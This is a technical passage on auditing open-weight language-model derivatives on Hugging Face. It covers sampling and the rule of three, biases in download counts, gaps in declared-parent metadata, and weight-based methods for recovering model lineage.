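An auditor may test 300 randomly drawn models and find none that behave harmfully. She can then calculate the largest true share of harmful models that would still leave a 5% chance of this result. The usual formula for the standard error is unsuitable here because it gives zero, which would mean that she knows the true share exactly. If the true share is p, the chance that n random draws include no harmful model is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

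By the rule of three, the limit for 300 clean tests is 1%, or about 4,400 of the 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean tests, or about three weeks on one machine at ten minutes each.

If the draws are download-weighted, the 1% applies to downloads instead of models. In the example, 1% of downloads is about 10,000, which could cover 100 of the unpopular derivatives, or a tenth of all the models. The discrepancy is much larger on the whole hub, where theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of repositories had 99.2% of downloads in August 2026. If every model outside that 1.5% behaved harmfully and none inside it did, an auditor would still have about a 9% chance of making 300 clean download-weighted draws.

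### How uneven downloads are

Downloads were already very uneven when the hub was much smaller. For *The AI Community Building the Future?*, Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) collected data on 348,181 models in October 2023 and found that 71% had no downloads and 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. They didn't say which period these figures covered, but they most likely used the hub's ordinary "downloads" field. That field counts downloads over the last 30 days, according to documentation for the hub's data service quoted in a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics*. The zeros therefore probably don't mean that nobody had ever downloaded those models.

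The recent figures are hard to reconcile. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads in August 2026. With 2.96 million models on the hub, that leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. A year earlier, *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, under a stricter rule that ignores repeat downloads on the same day. Lifetime downloads should only accumulate, so the number should have risen. Deleted models or a change in the counting method might explain part of the fall, but nobody seems to have published an explanation. The distribution is clearly very uneven, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

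Another widely repeated figure is almost certainly wrong. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most-downloaded models, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the same percentage for 2,875 models, which its researchers chose by taking each week's top 200 over five years. Half of all downloads therefore come from a few thousand models, not a few hundred, and an audit covering that half would have to test about fourteen times as many models as the 200 figure implies.

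Figures for the whole hub are also a poor guide to downloads of language-model derivatives. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a mid-year report by Hugging Face, reports that models with under a billion parameters received 83% of all-time downloads. Many of these models classify text or images and can't answer a harmful request. An auditor should therefore measure how uneven downloads are on her own list before she chooses the bands.

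### A study with access to the logs

*Economies of Open Intelligence* is the most careful work on downloads so far. Its nine researchers, four of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They published the resulting dataset, which gives weekly downloads for each model, 2.2 billion in total.

Using the logs, the researchers counted each user at most once a day for each model. A server that fetches a model 500 times in one day adds one download, but a server that fetches it every night adds 365 a year. The researchers then removed every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, to exclude models that hardly anyone except the developer had used. This left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, with 97.6% of all downloads. The removed models averaged only about fifty downloads each. The cut-off therefore makes little difference to a download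 share, but it would be a serious flaw in a model share because it removes 55% of the models.

Old models posed a different problem, because software often keeps downloading them long after people have stopped using them. The researchers give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which downloads a small model called OPT-125M during its automated tests. Their main analysis therefore counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* also reports results with a six-month limit and with no limit. All three analyses show the same broad trend, with downloads becoming less concentrated for several years and then more concentrated in 2025. Without a limit, however, older models for classifying text and images have visibly more weight.

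An auditor who copies the one-year rule also leaves out real users. Mistral-7B-v0.1, a popular base model from 2023, would no longer have counted from autumn 2024, even if many people were still choosing it. The rule does less harm in an audit of recent uncensored models, because most of them are less than a year old.

To study the models in more detail, the researchers took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models stayed on the list for months, so the 53,000 weekly places went to only 2,875 distinct models. Trained annotators recorded each model's parent, its training methods and whether access was restricted. An expert then reviewed about a tenth of the labels and found that every field was at least 90% accurate.

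The researchers call this the head sample. It contains the most popular models rather than a random selection, and the revised version warns readers not to treat its results as the prevalence of a feature across the hub. Even by downloads, it covers slightly less than half of the hub. If an auditor tested all 2,875 models perfectly, the share of the hub's downloads that go to models with the feature could still lie anywhere in a range 50 points wide.

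The paper's figure of 4% of downloads for quantized copies comes from the head sample and covers all five years, so it doesn't show how steeply the share rose. By the researchers' count, models that use quantization received 3.8% of the sample's downloads in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. One account that repackages other people's models, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads among all models created in the year to August 2025. An auditor who leaves out repackaged copies because they add few new behaviours could therefore miss a large part of what people download.

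For some analyses, the researchers credit a derivative's downloads to the base model instead. They follow the recorded parents back to the earliest known ancestor and add the downloads to its developer's total. If a model has several parents, they use the first one listed, and a model with no known parent keeps its own downloads. This is a reasonable way to measure whose work spreads furthest, but it would be misleading in a safety audit, because the downloads of an uncensored Qwen fine-tune would count towards Alibaba's original model, which refuses far more requests.

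It makes sense to credit a repackaged copy's downloads to the model it copies, but not to the models that one was derived from. If an abliterated model has 2,000 downloads and its GGUF copies have another 30,000, then people have downloaded the modification 32,000 times. An auditor who counts only the abliterated model's own downloads gives it a sixteenth of the weight it should have. She can add the copies' downloads to that model's count and remove the copies from the list. If she suspects that compression has changed the behaviour, she can instead keep the copies as separate entries with their own counts.

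### Faults in the public counters

Outsiders can't repeat most of this work. For other people's models, the hub publishes download totals for the last 30 days and for all time, but not who downloaded what and when. Outsiders therefore can't remove repeat downloads by the same user. They also can't apply the one-year rule to an older model unless they saved its total at the right time. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers more detail, but only to organisations on paid plans and only for their own repositories. The dataset the researchers released stops in August 2025, so it contains none of the uncensored models made since Heretic came into wide use.

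The public counters use a much looser rule than the researchers did. Hugging Face counts HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without downloading it. Its rule for datasets is stricter, and according to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download. The documentation for models describes no such limit. AI World notes that people can download a model repeatedly to make it look popular.

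An error that affects every model equally does no harm. If every counter showed twice the true number, the selection probabilities and the download share would stay the same. The faults that matter are those that favour one kind of model over another, and there are several:

- In repositories with GGUF files, every such file counts. Someone who copies a whole repository containing ten quantized versions adds ten downloads, while someone who fetches the original model usually adds one. Hugging Face says that most users take a single GGUF file, which limits the damage. But about two thirds of the uncensored models in the 10a Labs survey are compressed copies, so even a modest bias could affect the result.
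- Some downloads don't count at all. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, an uploader reports that the counter ignored people who downloaded the real model but responded to a dummy configuration file.
- A Hugging Face staff member posting as yjernite, in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, lists further influences, among them private networks that hide a user's address, copies already stored on the user's machine and the removal of downloads identified as spam. The post recommends that researchers treat the counts as a noisy variable and allow for this in their results.

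The totals can also go down. A user who recorded them daily reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the all-time counts of three popular models had fallen by between 3.6% and 10.4% in five days that June. The count for one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, fell by 1.7 million. Hugging Face replied that it knew about the issue and was working on it. Auditors should therefore save the counts on the day they draw their sample, because they may not be able to retrieve the same numbers later.

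There is also some evidence that download counts are deliberately inflated. On 7 May 2026 a security company found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that it had passed 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) puts the count at about 244,000 within 18 hours, or nearly four downloads a second, and says the numbers were probably inflated to win people's trust. This is only a suspicion, and one case doesn't show how common the practice is.

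Even so, one false count can distort a small audit. If one more harmful derivative with 244,000 fake downloads joined the 1,000 in the example, it would receive about a fifth of all download-weighted draws. The download share would rise from 14.0% to 30.9%, although real users would be no worse off. An auditor can guard against this by recalculating the download share without each of the most popular models in turn, and by comparing the results for the 30-day and all-time counts. If the answer varies a lot, she should publish the range.

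The model share is much less vulnerable to errors in the download counts. Inverse weighting relies on the selection probabilities the auditor used, and she knows these exactly even if the counts behind them are wrong. Bad counts make the sample less efficient, but they don't bias the estimate as long as every model had some chance of selection.

A second source of data would help with the download share, but there is no good substitute for Hugging Face's public counts. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, relies mainly on those counts and supplements them with data from OpenRouter, a service that runs models for its customers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also considered OpenRouter but judged its range of models and users too limited. OpenRouter is probably even less useful for obscure derivatives, which few commercial services offer.

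### A confidence level without a random draw

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, studied file formats that can run hidden code when somebody loads a model, a security risk unrelated to refusals. In March 2024 they listed all 555,755 model repositories on Hugging Face, sorted them by downloads over the previous 30 days and analysed the top 4,023. They wrote that this sample size gave them 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error. This easily repeated mistake applies a calculation for random samples to a sample chosen by downloads.

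The arithmetic is correct. The usual formula for sample size is n = z²p(1 − p)/e², which gives about 3,400 when z is 2.326 for 98% confidence, p is 0.5 as the most cautious assumption and the margin of error e is 0.02. A random sample of 4,023 would therefore have been large enough. But the formula assumes that every repository has the same chance of selection, and this study took the top 4,023, leaving the other 551,732 with no chance. The margin of error describes how much results would vary between random draws, whereas sorting the same list again would produce the same 4,023 repositories.

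The sample contained 22,834 model files, and 13,466 of them (59%) used unsafe formats. The researchers concluded that 59% of models on Hugging Face were stored this way, which applies a result about files in the most popular repositories to all models on the hub. The share of models may differ from the share of files, because the repositories averaged nearly six model files each and one repository can hold the same weights in both a safe and an unsafe format.

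The 59% figure could be too high or too low for the hub as a whole. The main safe format, safetensors, dates from September 2022, so popular older models may use unsafe formats more often than the rest, but well-known developers may also take more care. Testing 400 random repositories from further down the list would have largely settled the question. The researchers had already collected the file names in all 555,755 repositories, so counting file extensions would have given a rough answer for the entire hub without downloading any models.

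The study describes the most popular repositories well and needs no margin of error for them. They made up only 0.7% of the hub but probably received most of that month's downloads, if the distribution was still as uneven as Osborne and colleagues had found five months earlier. If the researchers had weighted their results by downloads, they could have put useful bounds on the share of downloads that went to repositories with unsafe files. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* uses a similar list of the top 3,000 repositories and states plainly what the list covers and that the counts are for 30 days.

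Casey and colleagues also looked for deliberately malicious models. Their program monitored what 12,973 models did while loading and led them to 14 malicious files. To check the program, they examined a random sample of 383 models by hand, found nothing malicious and concluded that it had missed none. By the rule of three, the rate of malicious models in the population they sampled could still be as high as 0.8%. If they drew the sample from the same 12,973 models, the program could have missed up to about 100 malicious ones, seven times as many as it found. On average, a sample of that size would include fewer than one of the 14 they already knew about.

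## Declared parents and the gaps in the metadata

An auditor needs to know a derivative's parent before she can tell whether it has lost any refusals or is just a repackaged copy. The usual source is declared lineage, the parent that the uploader names in the base_model field. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing models by their weights, calls this field "optional, unverified, and frequently absent". An uploader can name any model as the parent. In September 2024 the makers of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune, and the claims were discredited only when others compared its weights with those of existing models.

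According to Hugging Face, many programs automatically add metadata when they upload a model, and this can include the parent's name. The configuration file may also contain a setting called _name_or_path, which typically records where the program loaded the starting model from.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, looked for both traces in 317,133 language models and found at least one for 93% of them. Many traces pointed to a folder on the uploader's machine, such as "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x" for a compressed copy of BLOOMZ-560M. After the researchers discarded these and any names that matched no model in their dataset, 150,951 parent–child pairs remained, so fewer than half of the models had a usable parent. Where both traces gave a parent's name, the names matched, but this is only weak evidence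 that they are right, because the same program can write both.

### Why lineage is not a tree

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, propose mapping every model in a Model Atlas. Like UFinder's network, it is a directed graph, with arrows from parents to derivatives. It has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, because weights have to exist before anyone can alter them. Declared lineage can break this rule. Ajibode and colleagues had to allow for models that listed themselves as their own parent.

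A tree allows each model at most one parent, so it can't represent merges. Suppose two people fine-tune model A into B and C, and a third person averages the weights of B and C to make D. D has two parents and descends from A through both. If B is uncensored and C isn't, an auditor who records only C as the parent will miss the most likely reason for any uncensored behaviour in D.

Researchers often keep only one parent anyway, because counting is easier in a tree. Laufer and colleagues used the first parent listed when they measured the depth of model families, and Ajibode and colleagues used the one with the most downloads. Choosing by downloads is risky in a safety audit, since an uncensored parent will often have fewer downloads than an official one and so be dropped. Horwitz and colleagues found that people make many merges with a few popular tools, which help auditors by typically writing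 the parents' names into the model card.

### Missing, incomplete and wrong parents

The simplest fault is an empty `base_model` field. In *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, a Hugging Face employee asked bartowski, who had uploaded a GGUF copy of a model, to add the parent so that the hub could display the link. Bartowski agreed and promised to include it in future. Until someone fills in the field, such a copy is missing from its parent's model tree, and an auditor who finds it another way may count it as an unrelated model.

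Sometimes the metadata gives the parent but not the method. The configuration file for rockchatbot, a small chatbot, lists microsoft/DialoGPT-small as the starting point but doesn't show what the chatbot's maker did to that model. An auditor can't tell from the file whether rockchatbot is a fine-tune or a plain re-upload.

An uploader can also name the wrong ancestor within the right family. If someone makes a GGUF package from an abliterated Qwen model and enters the original Qwen model as the parent, the listing names a real ancestor but omits the step that removed the refusals. An auditor who excludes repackaged copies would mistake the package for a copy of the official release and discard it. Ritch found a handful of models whose weights were close to those of the listed parent but closer to another model's, though this doesn't prove that the listings were wrong. Ajibode and colleagues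 mention another possible cause: a developer may copy the configuration file of a sibling (another model with the same parent) and forget to change the name in it.

Finally, the declared parent may be unrelated to the model. Ritch checked 101 declared parents against the weights and found two that didn't match. The models that declared them, gemma-2-2b-it-mic and Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, had listed models from Google and Meta. The difference in compliance rate between such a model and its supposed parent doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning.

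Comparing upload dates is an easy way to check for some of these errors. In more than 400,000 documented relationships, Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was older than the child 99.73% of the time, so a declared parent that is newer than its child is worth investigating. The comparison doesn't work for early models because, as Laufer and colleagues point out, the hub lists 2 March 2022 as the creation date for everything created before then.

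### How much is missing

Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models had a declared parent, at a time when the hub had over 1.5 million models. The share among derivatives is higher, because the full count includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare. If 30% of all models have a declared parent and a share d of all models are derivatives, then the share of derivatives with a declared parent is 0.30/d. That is 60% if half of the hub's models are derivatives and 33% if nine tenths are. Both values of d are assumptions, so the true share is uncertain.

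The paper also reports that over 60% of models have no model card, fewer than 15% report accuracy and 8% give licence details. Elsewhere it puts the share without a card at over 50%. The 60% figure conflicts with the findings of Laufer and colleagues, who found a card for 67% of models later the same year. The difference may arise because they counted every card, however short, including one of 11 characters.

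A model without a card can't declare a parent in the base_model field, because that field is part of the card. Even by the more generous count, this applies to a third of the hub. A derivative needs a card to appear in a family, which partly explains why Laufer and colleagues found that models with known relatives nearly always had cards.

An auditor can recover some missing parents by reading the rest of the card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derivatives, mostly fine-tunes, using their cards without the metadata block. Choosing the first model named in the remaining text gave the right parent 54% of the time. A more elaborate method, which predicts links from the graph's structure, ranked the right parent first 44% of the time. However, all the derivatives tested had known parents, and the cards of such derivatives are probably better than those of the models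 an auditor most needs to trace.

The remaining options are slow. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in missing metadata by hand, and Horwitz and colleagues manually inspected the 800 largest groups of connected models. Even a correctly named source model may no longer be on the hub, as was the case for 1,612 of the 33,870 they identified.

### Inferring the missing method

An auditor who knows a model's parent still has to separate repackaged copies from deliberately changed models. Ajibode and colleagues built SemFin, a program that uses a model's configuration file and tags to predict how the model was derived. It also predicts the model's licence, task, architecture and software library.

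The researchers started with a list of 1,048,575 models from January 2025. This is exactly the number of rows that fit below the header in an Excel worksheet, so a spreadsheet may have cut the list short. They dropped the half that had no task tag and kept the language models with a readable config.json file. Requiring that file probably removed most adapters, which usually have a configuration file with a different name. They identified only 2,276 adapters and similar models in the whole dataset, while the model tree for Llama-3.2-1B alone listed 617 adapters.

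To find the stated methods, they searched each model's configuration file, then its tags and then its name for keywords. For example, "4bit" or "gguf" indicated quantization, and "sft" or "instruct" indicated fine-tuning. This gave a method for 150,044 models and left 167,089, or 52.7%, without one. Some of those are base models, which have no method to state, so the actual gap is somewhat smaller.

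SemFin then makes its predictions in four steps:

1. It lists the names of the settings in the configuration file, ignoring their values, and adds the repository's tags. A quantized copy often has a setting called quantization_config.bits, for instance, and a text classifier often has one called problem_type.
2. It removes settings that most models share, whatever the method, and words that would give the answer away, such as "finetune". This leaves a vocabulary of 408 terms.
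3. It gives each term in a model's list a weight, which is higher for terms that few models have.
4. A series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, turns the weights into a prediction. Each of the five fields has its own series.

Derivatives keep 98% of their parent's setting names on average, so the program has to rely on small differences. The researchers tested it on 16,579 models that weren't in its training data and whose five fields were all known. They compared it with two methods from Horwitz and colleagues, which fill in a missing field by majority vote among a model's siblings or its nearest relatives. The table shows the share of correct answers, where a failure to answer counts as wrong.

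| Field | SemFin | Vote among siblings | Vote among nearest relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 97.7% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Library | 94.5% | 79.2% | 87.4% |
| Task | 91.3% | 68.4% | 69.7% |
| Method | 83.2% | 56.7% | 51.8% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 54.4% | 62.6% |

Voting does worse partly because it makes no prediction for isolated models. Where it makes one, it is about as accurate as SemFin on architecture and library, which seldom change from parent to child. For the method, its accuracy is still only 68% using siblings and 56% using nearest relatives.

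SemFin's 83% for method is probably too optimistic for the 167,089 unlabelled models. The researchers took the correct answers from keywords, so the figure measures how well SemFin reproduces keyword labels. Even without the words that exactly match a label, the tags and settings of the keyword-labelled models contain related clues. The unlabelled models are likely to offer fewer clues, because the search found no keywords for them.

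The researchers nevertheless used SemFin to label all of them and then counted chains, meaning routes from a model with no parent in the dataset to one with no children, with a known method for each link. They kept one parent for each merge and counted repeated steps of the same kind as one. The number of chains rose from 31,795 to 131,788, slightly more than fourfold. The abstract gives the increase as 75.9%, but this is the share of the final total that is new. Fine-tuning-only chains rose from 39% to 57% of the total, while quantization-only chains fell from 29% to 15%.

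The results for rare methods are doubtful. The number of models in chains consisting only of pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, rose 38-fold, from 91 to 3,493, while the dataset grew fourfold. SemFin's overall error rate is about 17%. If it had wrongly labelled 3% of the added models as pruned, that would explain nearly all of the increase.

SemFin found no new parents. The extra chains consist of links already in the metadata, which the program only labelled. It never examines the weights, so it can't test whether the named parent is the true one. It is also poorly suited to finding abliterated models, because someone can edit weights directly without changing the configuration file, and direct editing isn't among the methods it predicts. An auditor could reasonably use it to pick out likely quantized copies, but not to confirm ancestry.

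### The shape of declared families

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from the tags that the hub derives from declared parents. Each tag records one link, with the parent's name and the type of relationship. To study inheritance, they kept only the 191,072 fine-tuning links. They excluded merges so that every model had one parent, and adapters and quantized copies because these seldom have descendants.

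The researchers counted 40,922 grandparent–parent–child chains of fine-tuning. Each model in a tree has at most one grandparent, so each chain ends in a different model, and about 21% of the fine-tunes therefore came from another declared fine-tune. About 6% also had a known great-grandparent. When the researchers included the other kinds of link, some models were nearly 40 generations deep.

Language models have deeper families than these hub-wide figures suggest. Horwitz and colleagues found that only 55% of language models were one step from the root, compared with over 96% of vision models.

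The families also vary greatly in size. A family with n fine-tunes contains n(n − 1)/2 sibling pairs. If the 191,072 fine-tunes were in families of ten, there would be about 860,000 pairs. Laufer and colleagues counted almost 120 million, so a few parents have thousands of fine-tunes each.

To measure how similar related models are, the researchers then turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, with rarer terms counting for more. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 0 for two models with no terms in common and 1 for two with the same terms in the same proportions. Relatives were more similar than random pairs, but siblings were more similar to each other than to their parent, which wouldn't happen if each fine-tune changed at random.

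A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a parent model's metadata has five terms: English, French, German, a Llama licence and text generation. Two people fine-tune the model with the same program. Both new models list English, text generation, an Apache licence and a tag added by the program, and each also has one unique tag. If all terms count equally, the siblings share four of their five terms, for a similarity of 0.8. Each shares only two with the parent, for a similarity of 0.4.

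Fine-tunes tend to list fewer languages than their parents, though they usually keep English. The licence differs between parent and child in 15% of cases, often becoming more permissive. The task differs in 23%, so an auditor who searches only for the parent's task can miss some of the parent's derivatives. A fine-tune's model card is about half as long as its parent's, which leaves fewer clues for tracing the next generation.

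These results don't show that siblings behave alike or that an auditor can predict a model's test scores from its relatives, because the researchers compared descriptions rather than weights or answers. The largest families also supply most of the sibling pairs, so the averages mostly reflect those families. An auditor who guesses a missing parent by looking for the most similar metadata will often pick a sibling instead.

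### What an audit of declared derivatives leaves out

When a fine-tune doesn't name its parent, an auditor who includes only models with a declared parent loses both that fine-tune and all of its descendants from the family. In the Granite family, all the later generations descended from two of the eighteen direct children. If those two had left the parent field empty, a search starting from the base model would have found 16 derivatives instead of 146.

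The loss grows with each generation. If uploaders fill in the field correctly with probability q, independently of one another, a search from the base model reaches a derivative k generations down with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.7, it finds 70% of the children, 49% of the grandchildren and 17% of the fifth generation. The search therefore under-represents models that people have altered several times, and each alteration may weaken refusals.

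Models with no declared parent may also differ from the rest in other ways. Standard training programs and merging tools can fill in the parent automatically, so uploads prepared by hand are more likely to lack one. Uploaders might also leave the field empty to hide that a model is uncensored, or fill it in to advertise an uncensored version of a famous model. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, so an auditor can't assume that models with no declared parent are either safer or more harmful than the rest.

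Leaving them out therefore risks a large coverage error, which she can reduce by sampling models with no declared parent separately. She can send a model harmful requests without knowing its ancestry, which she needs only to interpret the result. If she tests 200 such models and 40 of them answer most of the requests, she has to trace only those 40 to find out which lost their refusals and which never had any. To estimate a rate for derivatives alone, she also needs to know how many of the other 160 are derivatives, which she can estimate by tracing a random subsample.

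## Recovering lineage from the weights

When a model's metadata doesn't name its parent, an auditor can look for the parent by comparing the model's weights with those of possible ancestors. The result is recovered lineage, as opposed to the declared lineage in the metadata. The comparison doesn't depend on what the uploader wrote, so it can also show that a declared parent is wrong.

### Why relatives have similar weights

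A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, which training then adjusts. Many different sets of weights would work equally well, and which set a model ends up with depends on its starting weights. Two teams can train the same design on the same text and get models that behave alike but whose weights have almost nothing in common. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the child's weights stay close to the parent's.

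Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why traces of the starting point persist. Some changes to a model's weights, such as reordering its internal units, do not affect its output. Training pushes the weights only in directions that reduce the model's errors, so it does not push them toward these changes, and the arbitrary choices in the random starting values survive. The argument is exact for some training methods and approximate for AdamW, a widely used one. The researchers still found a very strong signal in models trained with AdamW on trillions of further tokens (words or fragments of words).

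The simplest way to compare two sets of weights, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

Suppose a parent has only four weights, (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4), and fine-tuning changes them to (0.52, −0.19, 0.08, 0.41). The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.999. An unrelated model with the weights (−0.3, −0.1, 0.5, 0.2) has a cosine of 0 with the parent. With so few weights, two unrelated models could easily look similar by chance, but the size of the cosine between unrelated models is typically about 1/√n for n weights, or 0.001 for a million.

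Real models that share no ancestor can score well above that. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.089 between Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture but was trained separately, and 0.158 between Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It also reports that training produces a common pattern in all models of this general design, which the paper's measure removes before comparing them. An auditor therefore needs to know how unrelated models normally score to interpret a result.

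### A test of independence

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The test tries to refute the null hypothesis that the two models' weights are independent because they were trained from separate random starting values. If the test refutes this, the models share ancestry, either because one descends from the other or because both descend from a third. A model whose only link to another is that it was trained on the other's answers still counts as independent.

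For two models with the same architecture, the test works as follows:

1. Take the same layer from each model. It contains thousands of units, each with its own list of weights.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other.
3. Pair off the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how far the pairing keeps the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on.
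5. Convert this into a p-value, the probability of at least so good a match between independent models, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

The order of the units in a new model is arbitrary, so if two models are independent, every pairing of their units is equally likely. With five units there are 120 possible pairings, so a perfect match in order would occur by chance once in 120 times. Each feed-forward layer in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, so chance is not a realistic explanation for a perfect match. This reasoning holds whatever text the models were trained on, but it assumes that training treats all units alike, as the usual methods do.

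The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. These models included Llemma, which was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. As a harder check, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights. The p-values were between 0.12 and 0.82, so similar training didn't cause a false alarm. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2 70B.

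A second version of the test compares the units' outputs instead of their weights and works across different architectures. Its result behaved like a p-value on 141 pairs of unrelated models, but there is no proof that it always will.

Zhang and Goldstein's own test needs only one matrix from each model, the table that holds a list of numbers for every token. They take the tokens that both models share and find the rotation that best turns one table into the other. Between relatives, this is hardly a rotation at all. If each token has d numbers, the closeness of the match, t, can be at most d, and the p-value is roughly

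p = d! × exp(−t²/2).

With 4,096 numbers per token, any t above about 245 is significant, so the test can detect a related model even when the tables differ a lot.

### Building a family tree

A p-value shows that two models are related but not which one came first. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, made an early attempt to recover whole families, with a method called MoTHer:

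1. For each pair of models, calculate the straight-line distance between their weights in each layer and take the average. Models that are far apart go into separate families.
2. Calculate each model's kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie much further from the average than the rest. For weights w with average μ, it is E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])², where E means the average over a layer, and the method adds up the values for the layers. The researchers found that this statistic rises during general training and falls during fine-tuning, so the parent of a fine-tune should have the higher value.
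3. Give each possible parent–child link a cost, equal to the distance between the two models plus a penalty if their kurtosis suggests the opposite direction.
4. Use a standard algorithm to find the tree with the lowest total cost.

Suppose the distance is 1.0 between models A and B, 1.0 between B and C, and 1.4 between A and C. The two shortest links put B in the middle, which fits three trees: A → B → C, C → B → A, or B as the parent of both. If the kurtosis is 5.0 for A, 4.5 for B and 4.2 for C, and the penalty is 0.3, the distances plus penalties total 2.0, 2.6 and 2.3 respectively, so the method selects A → B → C, the tree with the lowest total.

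For LoRA fine-tunes, the method replaces the distance with the rank of the difference between two models, roughly the number of independent patterns of change. Two rank-8 fine-tunes of the same parent each differ from it by a rank of at most 8, but they can differ from each other by a rank of up to 16. The method therefore identifies the parent as the nearest relative of both.

Nearly all the tests used image-classification models. In four collections of 105 models each, MoTHer got between 83% and 100% of the links right, including their direction. It had to be told whether each model came from general training or fine-tuning, because the kurtosis rule reverses between the two. An auditor may not have this information for an undocumented model. MoTHer also leaves out merges, because its output is a tree.

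In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a third relative to work out which of two models is the parent. Suppose two people independently fine-tune the same parent. The weight changes from the parent to each fine-tune point in unrelated directions, so the cosine between them is close to 0. Measured from either fine-tune instead, the changes to the parent and to the other fine-tune point in similar directions. If the two fine-tuning changes are equally large and at right angles, this cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Of two models known to be parent and child, the one with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent.

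This rule gave the declared direction in 95.3% of decisions on a set of 176 language models from 16 families, and it did better than kurtosis on the same models. The correct answers came from hub metadata, so the figure partly measures agreement with what uploaders wrote. The rule can also fail when the child has changed much less than the third model. It works only if the cosine between the two changes is less than half the ratio of the child's change in size to the third model's. For a child that changed a tenth as much as the third model, any cosine above 0.05 gives the wrong answer, so lightly edited models are the hardest to place.

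Telling a parent from a sibling is harder still. Success rates for parent-child pairs and sibling pairs averaged 82.4%. An auditor who finds a close relative of an undocumented model can't assume that relative is the parent.

### Scanning a model without downloading it

A model with seven billion weights takes up about 15 GB, so downloading a large sample of such models is slow. The tool described in *modelDNA* reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model that size, in about two minutes. It can do this because files in the main format start with an index of their contents and the hub lets users fetch any part of a file.

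From each large matrix, the tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. It chooses them by a fixed rule that depends only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so in two models of the same shape the blocks are always in the same places. The tool can therefore compare the samples weight by weight. It stores four kinds of information, which together form a weight fingerprint of about 1.5 MB:

- how the spread of the weights (their standard deviation) changes from layer to layer
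- the short lists of numbers that scale or shift the values inside each layer, which are small enough to read in full
- the sampled weights themselves, for calculating cosine similarity
- the largest singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input in its main directions.

GGUF packages have a different layout, but the tool can convert the sampled blocks back to ordinary numbers. A 4-bit package of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. This matters for uncensored models because most of them are on the hub as compressed copies.

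The tool combines the four signals into a probability that the models are related. If it can't calculate a signal, it substitutes the average value for unrelated models. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and treats probabilities between 0.50 and 0.90 as unresolved. It also abstains when two members of the same family fit almost equally well, as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B sometimes do. The developers chose these rules because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship.

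The test covered 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent, with eight candidate parents for each. Two of the models were scored separately because the tool wasn't designed to handle them. The tool found no match for one of these, SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. For each of the other 13, it ranked the true parent first, with a probability of at least 0.94. None of 107 comparisons between unrelated models reached 0.90, and the highest was 0.66, which counts as unresolved.

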